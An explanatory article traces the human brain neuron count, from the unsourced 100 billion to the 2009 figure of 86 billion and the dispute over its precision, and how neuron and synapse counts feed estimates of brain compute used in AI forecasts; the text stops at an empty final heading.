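# The count of about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and its use in AI forecasts

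## Before 2009: an unsourced 100 billion and the first brain-computer comparisons

The adult human brain holds about 86 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. The figure comes from a count that Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published in 2009. Before then, most people who needed a number wrote 100 billion. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in the count because the brain is the only system known to do everything they expect of a future machine. If they can work out how much computing the brain does, they can use the falling price of hardware to estimate when that much computing will be affordable. Many such calculations begin with the number of neurons.

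### Neurons, synapses and FLOP/s

A neuron collects signals from other neurons, mostly on short branches near its cell body. When enough signals arrive close together in time, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, and a single neuron has a thousand or more of them. Synapses differ in strength, which is how much an arriving spike pushes the next neuron towards firing, and the brain appears to store most of its memory in these strengths. Artificial neural networks are programs that copy this arrangement in simplified form, using adjustable numbers for the strengths. Engineers call these numbers parameters, and often compare one parameter to the strength of one synapse.

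A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (numbers in a format like scientific notation). FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this unit to ask how much computing would be enough to perform the tasks a human brain performs. This amount, brain compute for short, can be expressed in FLOP/s even if neurons do nothing resembling floating-point arithmetic.

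Training a network takes far more computation than running it once, because training means running it on a great many examples and adjusting its parameters along the way. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier, which needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Brain compute corresponds to the compute needed to run a network, which is almost all the early forecasters considered.

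### Where the 100 billion came from

The first estimate, in 1895, was 3 billion neurons. By 1981 a figure of 1 trillion had been published, and around 1991 estimates settled at 100 billion. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the Oxford mathematician Goriely found no study behind the 100 billion figure and took its roundness as a sign that nobody had measured it.

As Herculano-Houzel recalled in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, she learned the 100 billion figure from the major textbooks. In 2007 she and her colleague Roberto Lent informally asked senior neuroscientists about it. Most believed the number had long been settled, but none could name an original reference.

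Textbooks also gave the brain ten glial cells, the cells that surround and support neurons, for every neuron, or a trillion glia in all. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel reviewed 150 years of cell counting in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells in the human brain* (2016) and found that tissue studies had always supported a ratio of about one to one, with 40 to 130 billion glia. The accepted ratio had therefore contradicted published data for half a century. The trillion glia were too many by roughly a factor of ten, while the 100 billion neurons, a lucky guess by comparison, were about 16 per cent above the 2009 count.

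### Multiplying up from the neuron

Early comparisons of brain and computer often used one multiplication, in whole or in part:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per second at each synapse × operations per signal

*The Computer & the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958) put the number of neurons in the brain at the order of 10¹⁰ (ten billion) "or somewhat higher". Von Neumann, a mathematician whose design most computers still follow, divided the brain's volume of about a litre and its power of about 10 watts by that number, and compared the results with the vacuum tubes and transistors of his day. Neurons were better by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹ on size and energy, but slower by a factor of 10⁴ to 10⁵. For the same size, the brain could therefore perform about 10⁴ times as many actions per second. He did not use this to estimate the brain's total operations per second. The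 figure of 10²⁰ associated with his book is a guess at the brain's memory in bits, which assumes that each of 10¹⁰ neurons receives some 14 signals a second and that every signal is kept for sixty years.

Later writers completed the multiplication. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, started from 10¹⁵ synapses rather than a neuron count, with each synapse handling about 10 impulses a second. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Kurzweil kept the total in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and counted each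 bit as one operation.

| Source | Neurons | Synapses in all | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | 10¹⁰ | – | – | – | no total |
| Merkle | not used | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2×10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom | 10¹¹ | 5×10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5×10¹⁷ (printed as 10¹⁷) |

Kurzweil and Bostrom use the same neuron count, so the factor of 12.5 between their estimates comes from their other assumptions. Bostrom assumes five times as many synapses and five times as many operations per signal, but half the signaling rate. Merkle's estimate is close to Kurzweil's only because he assumes ten times as many synapses working at a twentieth of the speed, and these differences nearly cancel. Replacing 100 billion neurons with 86 billion would lower Kurzweil's result to 1.7×10¹⁶ and Bostrom's to about 2.2×10¹⁷. Bostrom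 changed his result far more by rounding it down to 10¹⁷.

The last factor is the most uncertain, because it depends on how much of a neuron's inner working a machine has to copy. Bostrom assumed that simple standardised units would be enough. In a 2005 postscript he calculated the computing power needed to extend the detailed cell models of the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a piece of cortex, to a whole brain, and got about 2×10¹⁹. Three years later he and Anders Sandberg estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and 10²⁵ for a simulation that includes the cell's metabolism. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of such figures, lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸. No plausible revision of the neuron count could account for that range, which is a factor of 10¹⁶.

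Merkle also made an estimate that needs no cell count. Sending a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules, so a brain running on 10 watts can power at most 2×10¹⁵ such steps a second. To convert steps into synapse operations, he needed the average distance between synapses. The textbooks did not give it, so he inferred a distance of one millimetre from the tenth of a second that people take to recognise an image. The result is within a factor of five of his estimate from counting synapses, which is somewhat reassuring, though the agreement depends a good deal on the guessed distance.

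### Moravec and the retina

Merkle distrusted estimates based on counting parts. A year earlier, in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle (1988) had pointed out that estimates of the number of synapses ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and that nobody knew how many of them contributed to memory. He preferred the work of Thomas Landauer at Bell Communications Research, who had measured how much people retain of texts, pictures and music. Landauer estimated that people retain about two bits a second, or some 10⁹ bits in a lifetime, which is eleven orders of magnitude below von Neumann's figure.

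Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the same approach to speed. He looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do, and chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

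Moravec used the figure of 100 billion neurons only after estimating the computing power of the whole brain. Dividing the estimate by that figure gave each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron but enough for efficient programs that imitate neurons a thousand at a time. He also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain power to chess. The check adds little support because nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov could apply.

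In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in the 1980s he had extrapolated from the retina by neuron count instead of volume and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Merkle's retina argument also used neuron count and gave a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴. All of that hundredfold spread came from the textbook range he used for the number of neurons in the brain, 10¹⁰ to 10¹². The neuron count was still a serious source of uncertainty in 1989, and agreement on 100 billion removed that uncertainty before anyone had counted the neurons.

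In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed, Sandberg, then a computational neuroscientist, argued that retina and cortex differ too much in structure to be compared by volume. He compared them by neuron count instead, which made the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina, and concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But those ratios actually lower the total, to between 10¹² and 10¹³. His separate estimate, based on the links between small columns of cells in the cortex, was higher than Moravec's, at 10¹⁶. Moravec replied with a reasonable guess about evolution, that it can as easily build two small neurons as one of twice the size with the same material and energy, so tissue should deliver a steady amount of computation per unit of volume. He granted that the retina might be more or less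 dense in computation than other tissue, and had no way to tell which.

### The dates, and the objection about software

To forecast when supercomputers would match the brain, Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound and his own 10¹⁷ as an upper bound. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. The best machines would then reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. With the same doubling times, using 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion moves the upper dates by three to four months.

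Moravec asked when the power would become cheap, since he saw no reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. In the 1980s he expected 10¹³ operations a second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, and in 1998 he expected 10¹⁴ in cheap machines in the 2020s. He was, if anything, cautious about the hardware: among the computers already available in 2020, Carlsmith lists a chip, the V100, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. (Instructions and FLOP are different units, but not by enough to matter in estimates this rough.)

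Kurzweil's early forecasts were less accurate. In 1992 he predicted that a personal computer would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. By 2012, in a foreword to a new edition of von Neumann's book, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁶ operations a second only in the early 2020s. His estimate for the brain had barely changed in those twenty years, but his assumption that the power of neural computers would quadruple every 18 months had proved wrong.

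All of these dates are for hardware, and critics objected that a fast computer can't do what a brain does without the right program. Wlodzislaw Duch, a physicist who worked on neural networks, reminded Moravec of the fifth-generation computer project, whose backers had advertised logical inferences per second but achieved little. Hanson argued more narrowly that Moravec's evidence for AI improving in step with hardware came from chess, vision and speech, fields that many researchers had avoided because slow computers limited progress in them. Progress in other fields might be limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster machines would not supply.

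Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but he held that under existing conditions computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". He had watched mobile robots go from failing to cross a room in the 1980s to driving across the country, with processing power he still rated as equal to an insect's. He also sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20, when their computers become fast enough, and ten researchers with far larger computers reach it in year 14. Both results require the researchers to make the necessary discoveries in time, so Moravec was assuming what Hanson had questioned.

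The others also discussed software. Merkle called it a major challenge. Kurzweil wrote that speed and memory alone would not produce intelligence. He proposed copying the brain's organisation from increasingly detailed scans and then letting the machine learn. Some years later, in Edge's *The Singularity*, he described the software as the more controversial half of his forecast. Bostrom also proposed that the machine learn, with the rules and starting structure taken from neuroscience. He offered "a wild guess" that it would take fifteen years for neuroscience to provide enough of this knowledge.

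Computers reached the first of Bostrom's thresholds on schedule. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for a whole brain, and Bostrom added a note that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Moravec had not expected supercomputers to produce one, because their owners wanted them for physics. In March 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

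## The 2009 count and the dispute over its precision, 2005 to 2025

Nobody can count every neuron in a human brain, so any total is scaled up from a sample. The usual method is stereology, which estimates the number of cells in a tissue from systematic samples of thin sections. Stereology is hard to apply to a whole brain because the density of neurons varies so much. By the 2009 figures, the cerebellum, the tightly folded structure at the back of the brain, holds about 450 million neurons per gram, while the cerebral cortex, weighed with the white matter beneath it, holds about 13 million. Sampling the two in slightly wrong proportions therefore produces a badly wrong total.

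In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Lent published a way round this problem. They ground the tissue into a liquid and counted the cell nuclei floating in it, a method they called the isotropic fractionator ("isotropic" means the same in every direction). *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026) dates the counting of nuclei in ground-up brain to the 1950s. Herculano-Houzel and Lent combined it with a stain that picks out the neurons.

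### How the isotropic fractionator works

Herculano-Houzel (2014), in *The Isotropic Fractionator*, gives the full protocol. The investigator soaks the brain in paraformaldehyde, a fixative that makes the nuclei tough enough to survive grinding. The investigator then cuts the brain into regions, divides large regions into pieces of about a gram, and grinds each piece in a glass tube with a piston and a salty detergent. The detergent dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. Within half an hour, no specks of tissue remain. The investigator then rinses the last nuclei off the glass, adds DAPI, a dye that makes DNA glow blue under ultraviolet light, and tops up the liquid to an exact volume.

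Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly. The investigator puts four drops into counting chambers, glass slides with a grid of known depth, and counts the nuclei in a ten-thousandth of a millilitre of each. Multiplying the average density by the total volume gives the number of nuclei, and therefore of cells. The investigator treats another sample with antibodies that attach to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons and of no other brain cells. The investigator checks at least 500 of these nuclei for the label and multiplies the labelled fraction by the total number of nuclei to get the number of neurons.

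In an invented example, a gram of cortex makes 40 millilitres of suspension, and the four chambers show 92, 108, 97 and 103 nuclei, an average of 100. Of 500 nuclei checked for NeuN, 200 carry it.

cells = 100 × 10,000 × 40 = 40 million

neurons = 40 million × 200/500 = 16 million

With so few nuclei counted, chance alone would put the neuron figure off by about 7 per cent in either direction. Measuring a whole human brain takes weeks of such counts, and their chance errors largely cancel. The calculation doesn't use the tissue's original density or volume, so the shrinkage that stereologists have to allow for doesn't affect the result.

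Errors that recur in every piece do not cancel out. Herculano-Houzel says the method rests on a single assumption, that each cell has exactly one nucleus. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* (2025), which applies the method to fish, adds a second assumption, that the investigator has collected all the cells. Nuclei that burst in the grinder or stay on the glass lower the count. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) notes that the older nucleus counts drew the same criticism.

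Some neurons also lack NeuN, including Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum. This has little effect on the total. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*, report 28 million Purkinje cells, less than 0.05 per cent of the neurons in the cerebellum.

*Total Number Is Important* (2018), a defence of stereology, objects that the method requires the investigator to cut out each region accurately before grinding it, which rules out very small regions and single layers. The objection is weaker for a whole brain, because a misplaced cut between two regions moves neurons from one subtotal to the other without changing the sum.

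### Four brains from São Paulo

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, applied the method to the brains of four men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 who had died of causes unrelated to the brain and had shown no cognitive impairment. Each brain took four to six weeks to process. The team left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had severed it at different levels. They found 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons and 84.6 ± 9.8 billion other cells.

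| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons (billions) | Share of neurons | Other cells (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex with white matter | 82% | 16.3 | 19% | 60.8 |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 | 80% | 16.0 |
| Rest of brain | 8% | 0.7 | under 1% | 7.7 |

The neuron count for the rest of the brain is certainly too low, because some brainstem neurons lack NeuN. Azevedo and colleagues bounded the error by assuming that every cell in the rest of the brain was a neuron. Even then, those neurons would make up only 5 per cent of all the cells in the brain.

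The "± 8.1" is a standard deviation, which measures how much the four men differed from one another. Readers can easily mistake it for the margin of error of the average. It may also understate how much men differ, because similarity to the other brains was a reason for including one of the four. Azevedo and colleagues explain that they kept the 71-year-old's brain in the analysis because it had a similar number of cells to the others and slightly more neurons.

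The researchers cared less about the exact number than about whether the human brain is built like that of other primates. They found that it is, since a primate brain of 1,508 grams should have about 94 billion neurons, 9 per cent more than they counted. They added that exact numbers probably vary a good deal from person to person.

Four in five neurons in the human brain are in the cerebellum, so a total for the whole brain is mostly a count of the cerebellum. The elephant is the extreme case. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in one adult male African elephant, three times the human figure, with 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum. Its cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons. They took this as support for the view that human cognitive ability correlates with the number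 of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain. One elephant can't establish that, but it does show that a brain with more neurons need not be more capable.

### Checks against other methods

Miller and colleagues compared the isotropic fractionator with stereology in the primary visual cortex of a single chimpanzee. They ground up the region from the right hemisphere and counted the nuclei twice, once by eye and once with a flow cytometer, which counts stained particles as they pass a laser. They sliced the left hemisphere for stereology.

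| Method | All cells (millions) | Neurons (millions) | Neurons per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic fractionator, by eye | 998 | 652 | 126,000 |
| Isotropic fractionator, flow cytometer | 1,016 | 665 | 128,000 |
| Stereology | 961 | 695 | 146,000 |

The neuron totals agree to within 7 per cent. The densities differ by about 16 per cent, and the totals are closer only because the sliced region measured about a tenth smaller in volume. This agreement is good enough for a count of a whole brain.

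Bahney and von Bartheld did another check that year, on glial cells, using stereology and DNA extraction, which divides the amount of DNA in a tissue by the known amount in one nucleus. Herculano-Houzel cites both checks as independent confirmation that the method gives similar results to stereology in far less time. The 2016 review by von Bartheld and colleagues, which she co-wrote, also treats the method as validated.

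But neither check settles the human total, and the older stereological counts add up to well over 86 billion. Walløe and colleagues, at a stereology laboratory in Copenhagen, summarise counts from 94 Danes that found about 23 billion neurons in the neocortex of men and 19 billion in that of women. The neocortex is nearly all of the cerebral cortex. A separate count in 19 men found 109 billion granule cells, the tiny cells that make up almost all of the neurons in the cerebellum. The total for a man is therefore about 132 billion neurons, about 50% more than the 2009 count.

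Azevedo and colleagues inferred a total of 75 to 125 billion neurons from earlier work of this kind and called their own result compatible with it. It is, but a range that wide is not a demanding test. Two earlier studies of the cerebellum had given 70 and 101 billion neurons, so their count of 69 billion matches the first but is far below the second. The cerebellum accounts for 40 billion of the 46 billion neurons that separate the Danish sum from the 2009 total.

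The Danish group explicitly excluded the cerebellum when it judged the 2009 figures for the rest of the brain to be within the normal range. Its own count of four cerebral hemispheres with their deep structures averaged 19 billion neurons, against 17 billion for the same parts in 2009. The chimpanzee test also covered only the cortex. The methods therefore agree best on the part of the brain that contains a fifth of the neurons.

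### What four brains can establish

Goriely examined what the published data could support rather than the method. The 2009 paper does not list the four counts, and his repeated requests for them went unanswered, so he calculated them. The paper gives the lowest count, 78.82 billion, and the highest, 95.40 billion. The published mean and standard deviation give two equations for the other two counts, which he solved to get 79.72 and 90.30 billion.

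He then calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean, a range constructed so that it would contain the true average in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. The margin on either side is

t × s / √n = 3.182 × 8.12 / √4 ≈ 13 billion

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains and t is a multiplier from a standard statistical table. For large samples t is close to 2. It rises to 3.182 for four brains because a standard deviation estimated from four values is itself unreliable. The average for men could therefore be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The upper end is almost exactly the old figure of 100 billion, so on this evidence alone the 2009 count barely rules out the number it replaced.

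This interval is for the average, and a single person's count is more uncertain because people differ. Assuming again that counts follow a normal distribution, a 95 per cent range for one more man is 86 ± 29 billion, or 57 to 115 billion. Counting more brains would shrink the interval for the average towards zero width, but the range for an individual would stay at least as wide as the real variation between people. That variation is large in the neocortex, where the Danish counts ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion.

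Goriely could find only one other study of the whole human brain. *Cell number changes in Alzheimer's disease relate to dementia, not to plaques and tangles* (Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues, 2013) came from Lent's laboratory and used the isotropic fractionator. Its healthy comparison group was five women aged 71 to 84. Lent gave Goriely their individual counts, which were 62.1, 63.3, 67.3, 72.0 and 72.1 billion, all lower than any of the men's counts. The mean is 67.3 billion and the interval runs from 61.5 to 73.1 billion, ending where the men's interval begins.

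The two means differ by 19 billion neurons, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 31 billion. If the samples were otherwise comparable, chance in the choice of brains is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The study's other nine brains also averaged fewer neurons than those in the 2009 count. Four women with the plaques and tangles of Alzheimer's disease but no symptoms averaged 63.2 billion, and five with severe dementia averaged 67.8 billion.

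Those last five brains also show better than the elephant how a total can hide regional differences. The women with dementia had 29 per cent fewer neurons in the grey matter of the cortex than the healthy women, and less than half as many in the hippocampus and amygdala, which are important for memory and emotion. Their total was still slightly higher, because the disease leaves the cerebellum largely unaffected and ordinary variation in its neuron count outweighed the losses elsewhere.

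### Why the two counts differ

Brain weight is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference. The men's brains averaged 1,509 grams and the women's 1,291. Goriely calculates that if the number of neurons rises in proportion to weight, the women's mean scales up to 78.6 billion, well inside the men's interval. But the women's data show no such proportion. The lightest of the five brains, at 1,014 grams, had 72.0 billion neurons, while the second heaviest had the fewest. The published figures for the men are also evidence against strict proportionality, because the standard deviation was 20 per cent of the mean for brain weight but only 9 per cent for neuron count.

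The weight of the cerebellum may be more relevant than that of the whole brain, because the cerebellum accounts for about 15 billion of the 19 billion missing neurons. Andrade-Moraes and colleagues report that the cerebellum made up 8 to 9 per cent of brain mass in their groups, or 105 to 117 grams in the healthy women, against 154 grams in the men. The women's cerebella were therefore smaller by about the same proportion as their neuron counts were lower. This is consistent with a real difference in anatomy, but it doesn't explain why these women had such small cerebella.

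Goriely knows of no evidence that men and women with brains of the same weight have different numbers of neurons. The Danish neocortex counts showed no difference between the sexes in brains of equal size.

Age is not a much better explanation, although the women were on average twenty years older. In the Danish data, the neocortex loses about 9.5 per cent of its neurons between the ages of 18 and 93, so a twenty-year difference would account for a loss of 2 or 3 per cent. The cerebellum showed no overall loss of neurons with age, despite a marked loss in its front lobe. The oldest of the four men had the most neurons.

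The remaining possible explanation is a difference in laboratory procedure. Goriely suggests that each set-up may have had its own undetected systematic error, from the dissection, the drying of the tissue or the delay after death. In 2009 the team pumped fixative through the arteries and counted both hemispheres. In 2013 they immersed the left hemisphere in fixative, froze the dissected regions, ground them with a motor-driven machine and doubled the resulting count. Any of these changes might have lost some nuclei, and doubling the count would also double any error in it. Counting the same brain by both procedures would test whether the procedure affects the result.

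Herculano-Houzel and co-authors had suggested a simpler explanation in 2015, that people may just differ by 25 per cent or more, especially in small samples. Goriely objects that such variation should then have appeared within each study, where the standard deviations were only 9 and 7 per cent. The objection is sound for the women but weaker for the men, one of whom was in the sample partly because his count was similar to the others. The twofold range in the Danish neocortex counts also makes large differences between people quite plausible.

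### Lent's reply

Goriely concluded that nobody knows the number of neurons in the human brain. He would say only that experiments have found between 62 and 95 billion in nine people. He accepted that the imprecision does little harm in most papers, because they quote the figure only in their introductions. He was more worried about the rules relating neuron number to body weight, which researchers have derived from such counts and applied elsewhere.

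Lent (2025), *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, replies in the same journal and defends the figure against the criticisms of sample size and method. He stresses that human brains are difficult to work with after death and that much depends on a marker that labels all neurons and nothing else. This difficulty is a good reason for having only four brains, but it does not narrow the interval that four brains give. Lent's laboratory also produced the lower count, and a plain average of all nine healthy brains is 76 billion.

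The disagreement is partly about how precise "around 86 billion" is meant to be. A forecast of computing power usually needs a figure that is right only to within a factor of two, and even the Danish sum of 132 billion is that close to 86 billion. The data do not support the narrower claim that the average is 86 billion rather than 76 or 96 billion. Lent himself recommends caution in using estimates of neuron number, and argues that better ones are worth having for the study of development and disease.

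## From neurons to synapses to brain compute: the estimates of 2020 and the evidence since

Most estimates of brain compute depend on synapses, because the brain has thousands of times as many synapses as neurons and a machine may have to do some arithmetic for every spike that reaches a synapse. Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope can show them individually, and in human brains they start to decay soon after death. Researchers have estimated the total either by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, or by measuring the density of synapses in a small sample and multiplying by the volume of tissue.

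### Multiplying neurons by synapses

In the textbook *Principles of Neural Science*, Eric Kandel and colleagues estimate that the average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. With 100 billion neurons, the brain would have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. With 86 billion, the range becomes 8.6×10¹³ to 8.6×10¹⁴, a small change compared with the tenfold uncertainty in synapses per neuron.

Kandel and colleagues write that a neuron "forms and receives" this many connections. If the average includes both outgoing and incoming synapses, multiplying it by the number of neurons counts each synapse twice, and the true total is half the product. Nowinski (2024) halves the product for this reason in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a study of how much storage a full map of human synapses would need. Using published extremes of 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, he gets totals from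 1.5×10¹³ to 2.1×10¹⁵. The neuron count contributes a factor of 4.6 to that range, and synapses per neuron contribute a factor of 30.

Halving isn't always right, though. The figure of 30,000 comes from the neuroanatomist Javier DeFelipe, who divided about 4.5 million synapses in samples of cortex by the 158 neurons in the same tissue. He counted each synapse only once, so halving his figure leaves out half of them.

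A bigger error comes from applying a cortical average to the whole brain. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only about four or five synapses each. Nowinski uses the same averages everywhere, so he estimates that the cerebellum has more than five times as many synapses as the cortex. Measurements in mice contradict this. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, found some of the highest synapse densities in the cortex and low densities in the cerebellum. In humans, the cerebellum is also only a tenth of the brain by mass.

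Nowinski's method gives the cerebellum at least 34 trillion synapses, but a rough count by inputs suggests it has around 6 trillion. At five synapses each, the 69 billion granule cells receive about 0.35 trillion. Most of their output goes to the 28 million Purkinje cells. If each Purkinje cell receives 200,000 synapses, a common textbook figure, that adds 5.6 trillion.

The dispute over the neuron count therefore has little effect on the estimated number of synapses. The 40 billion extra cerebellar neurons in the Danish counts would receive only about 2×10¹¹ synapses.

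### Multiplying density by volume

The second method estimates the number of synapses without using a neuron count. In 2001 Yong Tang and colleagues used stereology with an electron microscope on the brains of five men and estimated 1.64×10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex. A 2003 review by Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues gives about 1.5×10¹⁴.

More recent electron microscopy has produced a higher density. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, needed a density to build their simulation, and took 6.6×10⁸ synapses per cubic millimetre from a human data set. They assumed that the density is the same throughout the cortex. The grey matter of an adult cortex has a volume of roughly 500 cubic centimetres, or 500,000 cubic millimetres, so the total is

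6.6×10⁸ × 500,000 = 3.3×10¹⁴ synapses

This is twice the estimate of Tang and colleagues. Divided among 16 billion cortical neurons, it comes to about 21,000 synapses each, double the textbook maximum. That figure is less surprising given the modelling reviewed by Eichler, Kruse and colleagues (2025) in *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*. In that modelling, a pyramidal neuron (the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex) in the upper layers of the human cortex has 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses, about three times as many as its rodent counterpart. DeFelipe's ratio is also in this range.

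In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed while treating a woman for epilepsy. The sample contains some 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. At that density, the whole cortex would have 7.5×10¹³ synapses, less than a quarter of the total implied by the density Pronold and colleagues used.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each sample includes. The block that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped extends into white matter, which has few synapses, and their software will have missed some synapses. Santuy and colleagues avoided cell bodies and blood vessels, so their density is too high for the tissue as a whole. Preparation also shrinks tissue. Their sample shrank to 86 per cent of its original volume, which would raise the density by 16 per cent without a correction.

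The samples are also tiny. Santuy and colleagues counted every synapse in three-dimensional image stacks instead of inferring the number from a few separate sections, but the volumes they counted add up to five millionths of a cubic millimetre. Even within one small region of the mouse hippocampus, the average density of excitatory synapses ranged from 1.6 to 2.5 per cubic micrometre across layers. A human sample from one layer of one area may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the cortex.

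Despite these problems, the density-based totals range from just under 10¹⁴ to a little over 3×10¹⁴. The cerebellum seems to add only a few trillion synapses, so these totals support the lower part of the textbook range. For a brain to have 10¹⁵ synapses, its cortex would need a synapse density about three times the highest of these estimates.

### From synapses to spikes

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer report, compares estimating brain compute to working out whether a pile of bricks is big enough to build a bridge, with only an old bridge to learn from. If 100,000 bricks could do what the old bridge does, then 100,000 are enough, although a better design might use far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, it is unclear what it would mean for a number of bricks to be "equivalent" to it. Similarly, his figure for brain compute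 is an amount that would be enough to do what the brain does, and he does not claim that the brain is equivalent to it.

The method he trusts most adds up the arithmetic for modelling the signals between cells. Carlsmith cites the 2009 count of neurons but rounds it to 100 billion, and takes the textbook range for synapses. He then needs to know how often a spike reaches each one. Bostrom had assumed 100 signals a second and Kurzweil 200. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1:

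10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes at synapses per second

His main evidence for the low rate is the energy that spikes use. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that the cortex has enough energy for its neurons to average 0.16 spikes a second. Even with assumptions that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses, he got only 0.94. At 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body.

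Electrodes often record higher rates, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes a second. But electrodes pick up active cells more easily than quiet ones. By one estimate, over 90 per cent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. The energy argument is the stronger evidence because it limits the average rate across all cells, including those that electrodes miss. It also changes the older estimates far more than any recount of neurons could. Replacing Bostrom's 100 signals a second with 1 cuts his result by a factor of 100.

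The next step is to choose a number of FLOPs for each spike. In the simplest model, the computer only adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOPs. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates 40 FLOPs for the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over some 20 milliseconds, so 100 covers his estimate and leaves a margin for details that nobody has worked out. The estimate for synapses is then 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

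This budget includes no computation for a synapse when no spike is arriving. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, even one FLOP per update would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, at least a thousand times as much as the same model would take if it updated synapses only when a spike arrived. Carlsmith regards the idle updates as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's tasks require. That is reasonable if a synapse's strength stays fixed between spikes, but the programmer's choice of when to update synapses can change the estimate by more than the uncertainty about their number does.

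### The neuron count and the decision to fire

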